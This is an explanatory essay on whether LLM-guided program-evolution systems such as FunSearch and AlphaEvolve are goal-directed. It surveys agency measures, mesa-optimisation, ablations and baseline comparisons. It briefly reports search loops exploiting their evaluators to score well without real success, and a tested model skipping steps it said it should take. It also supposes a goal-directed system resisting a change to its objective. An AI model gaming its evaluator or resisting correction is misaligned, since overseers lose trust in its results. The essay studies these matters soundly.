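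Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the value, since a β one-tenth as large gives the same predictions. The value is zero if the choices can't affect the utility. It also adds up over decisions, so a thousand independent choices like the one above give about 1,080 bits, even though the chooser is no more single-minded. Comparing a single reply from a model with a whole search is therefore misleading unless the comparison accounts for the number of decisions.

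Measured goal-directedness is low when the goal is easy to reach. In a test on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues measured a program that moved optimally towards a goal region. When they widened the region from one square to four, the value fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

### What a high value leaves open

A twenty-sided die could produce the 1.08 bits. If thirteen faces show the best edit and the other seven each show a different one of the remaining edits, throwing the die gives every edit exactly the probability the chooser gives it. The die contains no representation of a program, a score or a goal, and its bias toward the best edit comes from whoever labelled the faces.

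If the task varies so that a different edit is best each time, the die picks the best one only one time in eight on average, and its value falls to zero. But a table that lists a good edit for every case in the test would keep a high value, even though it also has no representation of why the edits are good. The measure uses only the choices and their effects, so it can't distinguish between a table, a habit from training and a calculation of consequences.

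The result also depends on which outcomes one measures. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if any utility function is allowed, a system that always responds in the same way to the same input has the maximum value with respect to its own actions. A bottle cap, for example, would have the goal of doing what bottle caps do. Measuring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal little. For a proposer, it is better to measure the effect of its edits on the score. A low value is not conclusive, since the system may be aiming at something nobody measured.

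### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A die would fail this test. So would a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The mouse can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time, so going right is best. If the ice made it slip three-quarters of the time, it would do better to set off to the left. A mouse that switches direction after a chance to learn about this change is responding to the effects of its actions.

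The test can also separate ends from means. If someone changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

One can treat a whole run of the spacing puzzle as a single decision about which program to deliver. If the fixed part of the program read each list of numbers backwards, the loop would favour different orders, so it adapts. If the evaluator then returned scores unrelated to the sets, the loop would no longer respond to how the list was read. But if people stopped using the results, the search would carry on as before. By this test, the loop's goal is a high score, and a large set is only a means to it. This fits the evaluator exploits, in which the search achieved high scores without finding large sets.

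Kenton and colleagues do not count an ordinary thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have designed it differently for a cooler. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. An evolved bin-packing rule is like the frozen policy, and the rule together with the loop that produced it is like the training process.

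A frozen proposer is harder to classify. Its weights can't adapt, but its replies may change if the prompt includes information that edits now have different effects. Whether this is a new policy or the same policy with a new input depends on how one draws the causal model. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the theory for separating ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other, without defining the difference. They note that the same system can count as an agent in one causal model and not in another. They prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree rather than give a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that their measure covers only the circumstances in which someone observed the system, and that changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to identify its true goals.

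The goals we find in a system also depend on how detailed our model of it is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an *actor* chooses actions on the advice of a *critic*, which predicts their reward. In a detailed model, these are two agents: the actor aims to follow the advice, and the critic aims to predict accurately. In a coarser model, there is one agent, which aims for reward. Both descriptions are correct. The search loop is similarly divided into a proposer that writes programs and a selection rule that compares them. So showing that neither part has a particular goal doesn't show that the loop lacks it.

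### Systems that search and systems that a search produced

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

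The loop literally fits this definition of an optimiser, because it searches through programs and contains its objective, the evaluator, as code. The evolved order for the spacing puzzle does not fit, because, like a bottle cap, it is a product of optimisation but does no searching itself. The program behind the 48-multiplication result is itself an optimiser, but with a different objective from the evaluator's. It minimises an error, while the evaluator rewarded a low number of multiplications.

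Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with training that produces a neural network that is an optimiser, although nobody asked for one. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training without anyone noticing. AlphaEvolve's matrix program is less worrying because people asked for a program that searches, and they can read its objective in the code.

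Whether the frozen language model is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm, so its replies can't settle the question. Any objective inside it would come from its training, because the search loop never changes its weights.

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers selection, in which a process tries options, gets feedback on each and finally keeps one. It leaves out control, another important kind of optimisation, in which there is only one path and every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try many flights and keep the best. It may steer by a formula without searching at all, yet it seems more like an agent than a bottle cap does.

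The loop is a selection process, in which a bad candidate wastes only computing time. The evolved bin-packing rule acts as a controller. It places each item permanently and responds to the free space in the bins, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. That makes it a step more goal-directed than FunSearch's cap set function, which ranks vectors without any information about the set so far.

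Control also matters inside a search, because choosing what to try next is a control problem when each trial takes a lot of resources. As Demski points out, if the resources needed for each evaluation grew without limit, a search would have to get it right at the first attempt. FunSearch's evaluations took little compute, so it could use a model whose proposals mostly failed. A search that uses 100 compute-hours on each candidate needs a model whose proposals succeed more often. So the more resources an evaluation takes, the more of the loop's direction has to come from the model.

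### Convergence despite disturbances

According to Kenton and colleagues, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that reliably reaches one of a few target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues towards them after a disturbance. The system doesn't have to contain a search. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly. Adding a robot that carries the ball round obstacles makes the whole system more robust, so it qualifies more strongly.

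The search loop withstands some severe disturbances. FunSearch emptied half its islands every four hours and continued to improve. If someone damaged a stored program, its descendants would crash or score badly, and selection would favour others. But the loop cannot correct for a change to the evaluator, and would optimise for a different target.

The movement is more predictable for some targets than for others. FunSearch could fairly reliably find a cap set larger than the starting function's 256 vectors, but it could not reliably reach the record of 512.

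An evolved ordering rule has no such tendency. If someone swaps two numbers in its output, the rule does nothing to put them back. A single call to the model is too short to show convergence over many rounds, although a model that reasons at length may correct its own mistakes within a reply. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's account leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. This is also useful for studying the search loop, because one can establish that the whole loop converges before deciding how much the model contributes.

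### Measuring goal-directedness separately from ability

A model can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by comparing a model's actual result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

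R is the result of the task, and the random baseline chooses actions at random. A value of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means no better than chance. The chooser with eight edits picks the best one 65% of the time. If it can recognise the best edit only 65% of the time when that is its sole task, its value is 1, because it does as well as it can. If it could recognise the best edit 90% of the time, its value would be (0.65 − 0.125)/(0.9 − 0.125), or about 0.68. The maximum-entropy measure gives 1.08 bits in both cases.

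Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of building blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A separate test measured how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with that accuracy to find out how tall the towers would be if the model fully used its ability.

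Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking by goal-directedness was similar across tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring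 it to full use of its abilities.

The result is directly relevant to AlphaEvolve, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash as one of its two proposers in the first published experiments. But the block tasks mostly tested whether a model keeps up its effort over many actions. In AlphaEvolve, the model writes a single reply, and if that reply is careless, the loop discards it and samples another. Selection can therefore make up for a lack of goal-directedness in the proposer, but this requires more samples.

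The method assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. It also measures only the goal stated in the prompt, although a model trained to keep its answers short may be following another aim. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside a model. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. Its moves became less accurate in larger grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

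Objects that only looked relevant affected the model's behaviour. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. So the stated goal explains most, but not all, of the model's behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small programs used to look for information in a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. A table of good moves would not need such a map. A similar study of a proposer could test whether its internal activity contains an estimate of how an edit will change the score.

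### Replacing the evaluator halfway through

In a first thought experiment, the search has been running on the spacing puzzle for a while, and its best program gives the set 1, 2, 4, 8, 9. Someone then changes the evaluator so that it adds up the numbers instead of counting them. The old winner would score 24. Trying the numbers in descending order from 9 gives 9, 8, 6, 5, a smaller set that scores 28.

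The loop would soon favour the new kind of program, because the database still lists the old winner at 5 and almost any new candidate would outrank it. If the new rule gave scores below 1 instead, the loop would adapt badly, because the old programs would keep appearing in the prompts until someone rescored them. A system whose goal was large sets would have a reason to resist the change or work around it, but nothing in the loop would act to bring the old evaluator back. The loop's goal, if it has one, is therefore whatever the current evaluator rewards.

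The maximum-entropy measure depends on how we describe that goal. Suppose the loop's choices are like those of the chooser with eight edits, and the best edit under the new rule is always different from the best edit under the old one. The value stays at 1.08 bits per choice if we measure against the current score. If we instead use the old score for the whole run, half of which comes after the change, the loop picks the best edit only 35% of the time and the value drops to 0.24 bits.

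The frozen proposer may adapt immediately if its prompt describes the new rule. If not, its replies will change only as different programs appear in the prompt. A program copied out of the database before the change stays as it was.

### Hiding the scores from the proposer

Now suppose the proposer receives no scores and no hint about which program is better, but selection works as before. FunSearch came close to this, since its only hints were the comments in its prompts and the order of the programs.

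The loop would still pass every test it passed before. It would search with an explicit objective, adapt to a new evaluator and recover from the loss of stored programs, though perhaps more slowly. The loop can therefore be goal-directed even if its proposer doesn't aim at the score.

The model would still get information about the score indirectly, because selection favours high-scoring programs for its prompt. Its edits might even be good enough to produce a high value on the maximum-entropy measure, because sensible changes to good code often improve it. Everitt and colleagues' measure would not apply, because nobody has given this model a goal that it could pursue with more or less effort.

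Combining this experiment with the previous one would reveal more. If the evaluator changes while the scores are hidden, the model's edits can shift only after selection has changed the examples. A model that is shown the scores and the new rule could shift in its next reply. Comparing the two would show how much the model itself responds to the objective. The opposite experiment removes selection and leaves the scores visible, and the next section covers experiments of this kind that have been run.

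### Leaving the program in a changed environment

The last thought experiment uses FunSearch's OR-Library rule for bin packing. The rule never leaves a gap of more than 7 but at most 21 units, which makes sense when every item has a size of at least 20. Suppose a warehouse uses this rule, and from one day on all its items have size 10.

Each bin holds 150 units, enough for fifteen 10-unit items. After twelve items, 30 units are free. A thirteenth would leave 20 units free, a gap the rule avoids, so the rule opens a new bin. It therefore uses 15 bins for 180 items, while best fit uses 12. The rule keeps wasting this space for as long as the warehouse uses it.

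The prediction that the rule will use few bins now fails, but the description of its mechanism is still accurate. The rule also fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it doesn't adapt. If people noticed the waste and ran the search again with small items, the larger system of people, loop and rule would adapt, as would the thermostat together with its designers.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in trained systems. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a system that learned to reach doors behaves just like one that learned to reach red things. The difference appears only when the doors are blue. Similarly, avoiding certain gaps coincided with using few bins until the items became smaller.

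An evolved program that searches while it runs could do better if it receives the scoring function for each new problem as an input, because it can then look for objects that suit the new conditions. A program with the objective written into its code will keep optimising the old objective, possibly very well.

### Where the accounts differ

The answers for the search loop and for a simple evolved rule are fairly clear. The accounts differ more on the model and on evolved programs that search:

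| Account | Search loop | Frozen proposer | Simple evolved rule | Evolved search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does a goal help to predict it? | Yes | A little in FunSearch, more in AlphaEvolve | Hardly | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt to different effects? | Yes | Only through its prompt | No | Only if it receives the scoring function as an input |
| Hubinger and colleagues: does it search for an explicit objective? | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes |
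| Demski: selection or control? | Selection | Control, when samples are expensive | Control at most | Selection |
| Flint: does it converge despite disturbances? | Yes, on modest targets | Not within one short reply | No | Often, within its time limit |

The disagreement over whether the evolved search program is goal-directed is mostly about how to use the term, because people can read the program's code to find out what it searches for, when it stops and whether its objective can change.

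We don't know whether the proposer calculates how an edit will affect the score or has learned which edits usually look like improvements. Either kind of model could write the same code, and the loop's scores can't distinguish them because the evaluator grades the program, not the process that wrote it. The two would behave differently if the evaluator changed in an unfamiliar way, and a probe might also find differences inside them.

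## How much of the direction comes from evolution

The search loop as a whole tends towards high scores, but this could have several causes. If most of the improvement comes from selection, which builds on whatever has scored well, the direction arises in the loop. If training had already made the language model likely to write good programs, much of the direction existed before the search began. And if people formulated the problem so well that almost any sensible search would succeed, the direction comes from them.

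"Evolution" also covers three different steps. The first is keeping the best program at the end, which any search can do, even one that samples programs independently. The second is putting earlier programs into later prompts, as a loop does, so that the model can improve on them. The third is preferring high-scoring programs for those prompts, as an evolutionary loop does, and only this preference is selection in the strict sense.

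Building on earlier programs matters most when a good program needs many separate improvements. If it needs 15, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a reply, a loop that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 330 replies on average. A model that starts afresh each time needs about 10³⁰ replies to get all 15 in one. But improvements are rarely independent. A model that knows a standard method can write many of them at once, which leaves much less for the loop to add.

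### OpenEvolve and the problem of 26 circles

Google DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's code, so researchers test these explanations mostly on open counterparts. Asankhaya Sharma introduced an early one, *OpenEvolve* (2025), in the same month that AlphaEvolve appeared. It copies AlphaEvolve's loop, including the search-and-replace edits. *RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvolve's database as a combination of islands and a MAP-Elites archive.

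Its main test was a problem from the AlphaEvolve white paper. The task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586.

OpenEvolve's first program put one circle in the middle and the rest in two rings around it, which gave a sum of radii of about 1.87. By generation 10 the search had found a hexagonal arrangement with a sum of 2.18, and by generation 100 a staggered grid with 2.32. These programs all set the positions directly. The final program instead passed the positions and radii to a standard numerical optimiser, which reached 2.634.

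The developer contributed to this last jump. The search ran in two phases, and for the second the developer increased the population from 60 to 70, the number of islands from four to five, and the amount of exploration. The developer also rewrote the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. Because all this changed at once, the run doesn't show how much the new prompt contributed, but the winning program used the kind of technique the prompt suggested.

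### ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* presents an open system designed to need fewer samples. It beat AlphaEvolve's result for 26 circles after 150 samples. The developers made three changes to the loop. A new rule for choosing parents balances high-scoring programs against unexplored ones. A filter, which uses a language model to judge novelty, compares each new program with the stored ones and rejects near-copies before they reach the evaluator. The system also learns during the run which of several language models makes the most useful proposals, and calls that model more often. In Sakana AI's own tests on the circle problem, all three changes reduced the number of samples needed.

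The prompt may also have helped. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this problem includes the best known sum, advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommendations for particular optimisation routines. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with a minimal one. It reached its published result in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt. With so few runs, the difference could be luck. If the prompt had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that those four included all three expert-prompt runs.

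The same hints did not help other methods. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to two simpler searches, both did worse than with the minimal prompt. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that the system tended to make.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes another open system, which alternates between refining good programs and exploring, and explores more when progress stalls. To refine, it picks a parent program with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the program's rank, and shows the model that program's ancestors. For the three programs stored in the spacing puzzle, these probabilities would be 55%, 27% and 18%, a far weaker preference for the best program than FunSearch's. To explore, it picks a program and a prompt at random, and another model rewrites the prompt. In both cases, the first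 model also sees a few other programs as inspiration.

Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on nine problems, using the same small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and equal budgets. Over three runs, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six. The results for 26 circles from these studies differ as follows:

| Search | Proposer | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
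| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 models | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, techniques suggested | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.634 |
| OpenEvolve, minimal prompt | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 2.541 |
| OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve's comparison | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.6245 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 models | 2.63598 |
| ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve's comparison | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.61551 |
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.63598 |

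The best results from AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve differ by about 0.0001. ShinkaEvolve's results differ by 0.02 between two set-ups, and OpenEvolve's by more than 0.09. So a comparison that doesn't hold the model, prompt and budget constant gives little evidence about which evolutionary loop is better.

### What ablations can separate

An *ablation* removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. In one ablation, FunSearch did much worse when random edits replaced the language model, even though selection still operated, so selection alone does not explain its results.

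Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The "no evolution" version gave the model the same initial program every time, "no context" left problem-specific information out of the prompt, and "small model only" removed the stronger model. They also tested a version that didn't evolve the prompts and, for matrix multiplication, one in which the search could change only the error function instead of the whole program. Each change made the results clearly worse.

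The AlphaEvolve paper plots these results as average score against computing budget, with three runs per curve. The curves show that every component helped on these two tasks, but not how much each contributed. If a search needs both a good prompt and good parent programs, removing either can eliminate the whole gain, so each would appear to account for all of it. The "no evolution" version also removes both the model's access to earlier programs and the selection among them. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs would have separated the two effects.

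Assumpção and colleagues compared the full CodeEvolve system with "no evolution" and with "naive evolution", which explores and refines programs without CodeEvolve's special operators. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, naive evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to match AlphaEvolve. On the 32-circle problem, CodeEvolve still beat AlphaEvolve when they removed the ancestor programs, but not when they removed the inspiration programs. Seeing a variety of programs therefore seems to matter more than seeing one program's history, at least for this problem and this model.

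### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni and colleagues tested two baselines that don't use scores to choose which programs go into the next prompt. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran successfully and adds them, with their scores, to the next prompt. After ten such generations it starts again from scratch. Sequential sampling is close to the experiment suggested in the previous section, which removes selection but leaves the scores visible to the model.

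They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had $20 per problem for model calls and the same minimal prompt. All used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so the models could not have memorised them. AlphaEvolve's results are in the table for reference only, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger:

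| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
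| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five, tied on two and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. The averages very slightly favour sequential sampling. These results show that a loop without selection can do about as well for $20, though they do not show that selection is useless.

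The comparison has limitations that could favour either side. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time. The baselines used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper ones. But the researchers also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour after finding the defaults uncompetitive, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

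To see whether the result depended on the budget, they estimated how often a baseline would have matched ShinkaEvolve with less money. Suppose that c of n independently sampled programs reach ShinkaEvolve's score, and that the budget pays for k programs. The chance that at least one of the k succeeds is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With n = 2,000, c = 4 and k = 500, for example, it is about 68%. Both baselines compared well at every budget up to $20. They were also faster because independent programs can run in parallel. They finished in one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

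The researchers found similar results outside mathematics. On ten tasks that involved writing heuristics for hard optimisation problems, each method generated 50 programs, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight tasks. On ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling did better than AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched AIDE on only two. For these competitions, the baselines needed an extra step in which the model corrected its program until it ran, so they depended on feedback from errors even without selecting programs by score.

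When the score is noisy, selection can favour programs that were merely lucky. Gideoni and colleagues also had the methods design *scaffolds*, programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer competition questions. Each scaffold answered 30 questions three times. If 50 scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 50%, and each answer were an independent coin toss, the best score would average about 62%. In the actual experiment, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. On those questions, they all did worse than a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. When the researchers evaluated each scaffold ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. Independent sampling found a better scaffold once the researchers retested the most promising ones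 before choosing.

### When building on earlier programs pays

The kissing number problem is the clearest counterexample to the idea that simple sampling is enough. Both baselines found 438 spheres in 11 dimensions, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve found only 402, so adding selection was not enough to match AlphaEvolve at this budget. AlphaEvolve probably spent much more, and its search mode let each program start from the best arrangement so far, with a time limit such as 1,000 seconds. The baselines' programs ran for at most five minutes and did not inherit an arrangement in this way.

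Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's searches on these problems began from simple or random constructions, so a starting arrangement close to the record does not explain its 593 spheres. It most likely reached that number by accumulating many improvements, and keeping the best arrangement at each step is a form of selection. But nobody has published the same search with the same budget and no selection, so the size of selection's effect is unknown.

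Longer searches also seem to help with the second autocorrelation inequality, which bounds a quantity computed from a function and shifted copies of itself. ShinkaEvolve did clearly better on this problem than either baseline. Assumpção and colleagues list a later AlphaEvolve result of 0.961, well above every value in the table, so the $20 searches stopped far short of what was possible.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets. They cite a later study of formal proof search in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But proof search is a different kind of problem, and the result doesn't explain the missing 155 spheres.

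Program evolution is more elaborate than greedy search, but it showed no visible advantage on a problem studied by Xu and colleagues. They looked for sets of grid points that cannot be split into two parts whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes around them) share a grid point. It is unknown whether such a set can have 11 points in three dimensions or 21 in four. In both cases, the best sets OpenEvolve found by evolving programs failed this condition at a single grid point, as did the best sets from a greedy search that moved one point at a time by at most one unit in each direction. The two methods had different budgets and starting points, and Xu and colleagues do not rank them.

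### What the model adds to selection

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. They compared a language model with random mutation on the same kind of program. A quantum error-correcting code stores k protected qubits in n physical ones. Its *distance* d is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the stored information unnoticed, so a code with d = 2 can detect one error but not correct it.

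One test of the model's contribution scored each approach by adding up the highest k it found in each of eight settings. The hand-written starting program scored 276, random search 299 and the language model 704. A genetic algorithm that made random edits to the same kind of program scored 1,037, using 14,000 evaluations compared with the language model's 213,000. Selection and random mutation were therefore enough to raise this score without a language model.

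But the genetic algorithm's codes were nearly useless, because none had a distance (d) above 2. A common measure of quality is kd²/n, which is 2 for the type of code the genetic algorithm converged on (k = n/2, d = 2) and 8 for a code found by the language model's search (n = 288, k = 16, d = 12). Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because the genetic algorithm received no feedback on distance, so it could not select for it, and had a much smaller budget.

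The language model's search did receive such feedback, but the scores were unreliable for the first three of its five campaigns. A fast method for estimating distance gave up to 24 for one code whose true distance was 2. At first, the search converged on a family of codes with high k that all had a distance of 2. An exact method could identify such codes in under a second, and the researchers built it into the evaluator for the last two campaigns.

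One of the model's edits would have been hard to produce by random mutation. The model recognised that the best code so far happened to keep its two variables separate, and it wrote a new strategy around this pattern. The program's score rose by 40%, but every code in the resulting family had a distance of 2 or 4 and so had little practical value.

The strength of the model matters less on easier problems. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a few calls to cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety. For Nikodym sets, described below, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More selection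 can therefore make up for a weaker model on some problems, but it did not on others at the budgets tried.

### What people put in

People decide what the search can find at all. The uncertainty inequality in the table concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Under certain conditions, they cannot both become permanently non-negative very close to the origin. The product of the two distances at which this happens is always at least some constant, and any particular function gives an upper bound on it. AlphaEvolve and the other methods searched among functions of the form

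$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the H are standard polynomials and the search chooses the weights α so that f(0) = 0. Every such function is its own Fourier transform, so the bound is the square of a single distance.

All the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and got no further. A search can't do better than the best function in the family it searches. Gideoni and colleagues then expanded the family by letting the sum run to n = 7, and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, still for $20. The change improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

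When the researchers limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at the same sum, 2.514. They found similar shared limits for two other problems after restricting the functions to ten steps. A tight formulation can therefore make the choice of search method almost irrelevant, but these tests don't establish this for cases where the space is large and no method comes near its limit, as with the kissing number.

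The starting program can matter as much as the space of candidates. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, broke ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles with a loop that cost $27.72 in calls to Claude Fable 5.1. The loop stored one best solver and a list of recent ideas and their results, with no program database or islands. On each iteration, it prompted the model to write a complete new solver, which replaced the stored one if its total score was higher.

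Sander's results show that the starting solver had broken all ten records before the first call to the model. Over 15 iterations, the loop raised the total for 12 targets from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%, and almost all of that gain came in the first $5 of spending. At least three-quarters of the improvement over the old records came from the starting solver. The model did contribute ideas, such as starting from hexagonal lattices.

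The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, even though adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The run shows that a strong model can improve a solver without a database, but selection may still be necessary, since the loop kept whichever solver scored best.

People can also influence the search with a one-sentence hint. A *Nikodym set* in a plane with q² points contains, for every point of the plane, all the other points of some line through that point. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets when q is the square of a prime. Without hints, it found sets that left out only about q log q points. When they repeated the experiment and told it that a set with about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found sets of size q² − c·q^(3/2) for a small constant c, and eventually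 matched the size in the hint. For q = 101², ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rose from about 94,000 to about a million.

The hint gave a size but no method, and the evaluator stayed the same. A selection rule that only compares scores is unaffected by information that a better score exists, so the effect must have come through the model. Perhaps the model stopped refining modest constructions and tried more ambitious ones. The hint may instead have helped the model recall something from its training, since mathematicians already knew a construction of this size. Georgiev and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the comparison, so the difference could be due to chance.

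More generally, they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. It tended to keep the basic idea of the advice in the prompt and get the most out of it. Novikov and colleagues likewise improved some of their matrix multiplication results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, although the 48-multiplication method came from a simple starting program.

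### How the direction divides

People provide part of the direction through the formulation, which has the strongest influence on where a search can end. The formulation determines which scores are reachable, and on several problems very different searches stopped at the same limit. It also determines what counts as an improvement, which is why quantum codes with high k could score well despite having no practical value.

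The model's knowledge provides most of the direction within a single step. Independent sampling does well because a strong model's first attempt at a familiar problem often already uses a good method. A weaker model seems to need the evolutionary loop more, which may be why CodeEvolve's ablations with a small open model favour evolution and the $20 comparison with Gemini 2.5 does not. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

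Selection matters most when improvements have to accumulate over many steps and when the proposer has little information about which changes would raise the score. At the extreme, a genetic algorithm gets all of its direction from selection. With a capable model and a small budget, selection's contribution can be too small to measure. It is probably much larger in long searches for objects such as AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, but the only direct evidence is AlphaEvolve's own ablations on two tasks.

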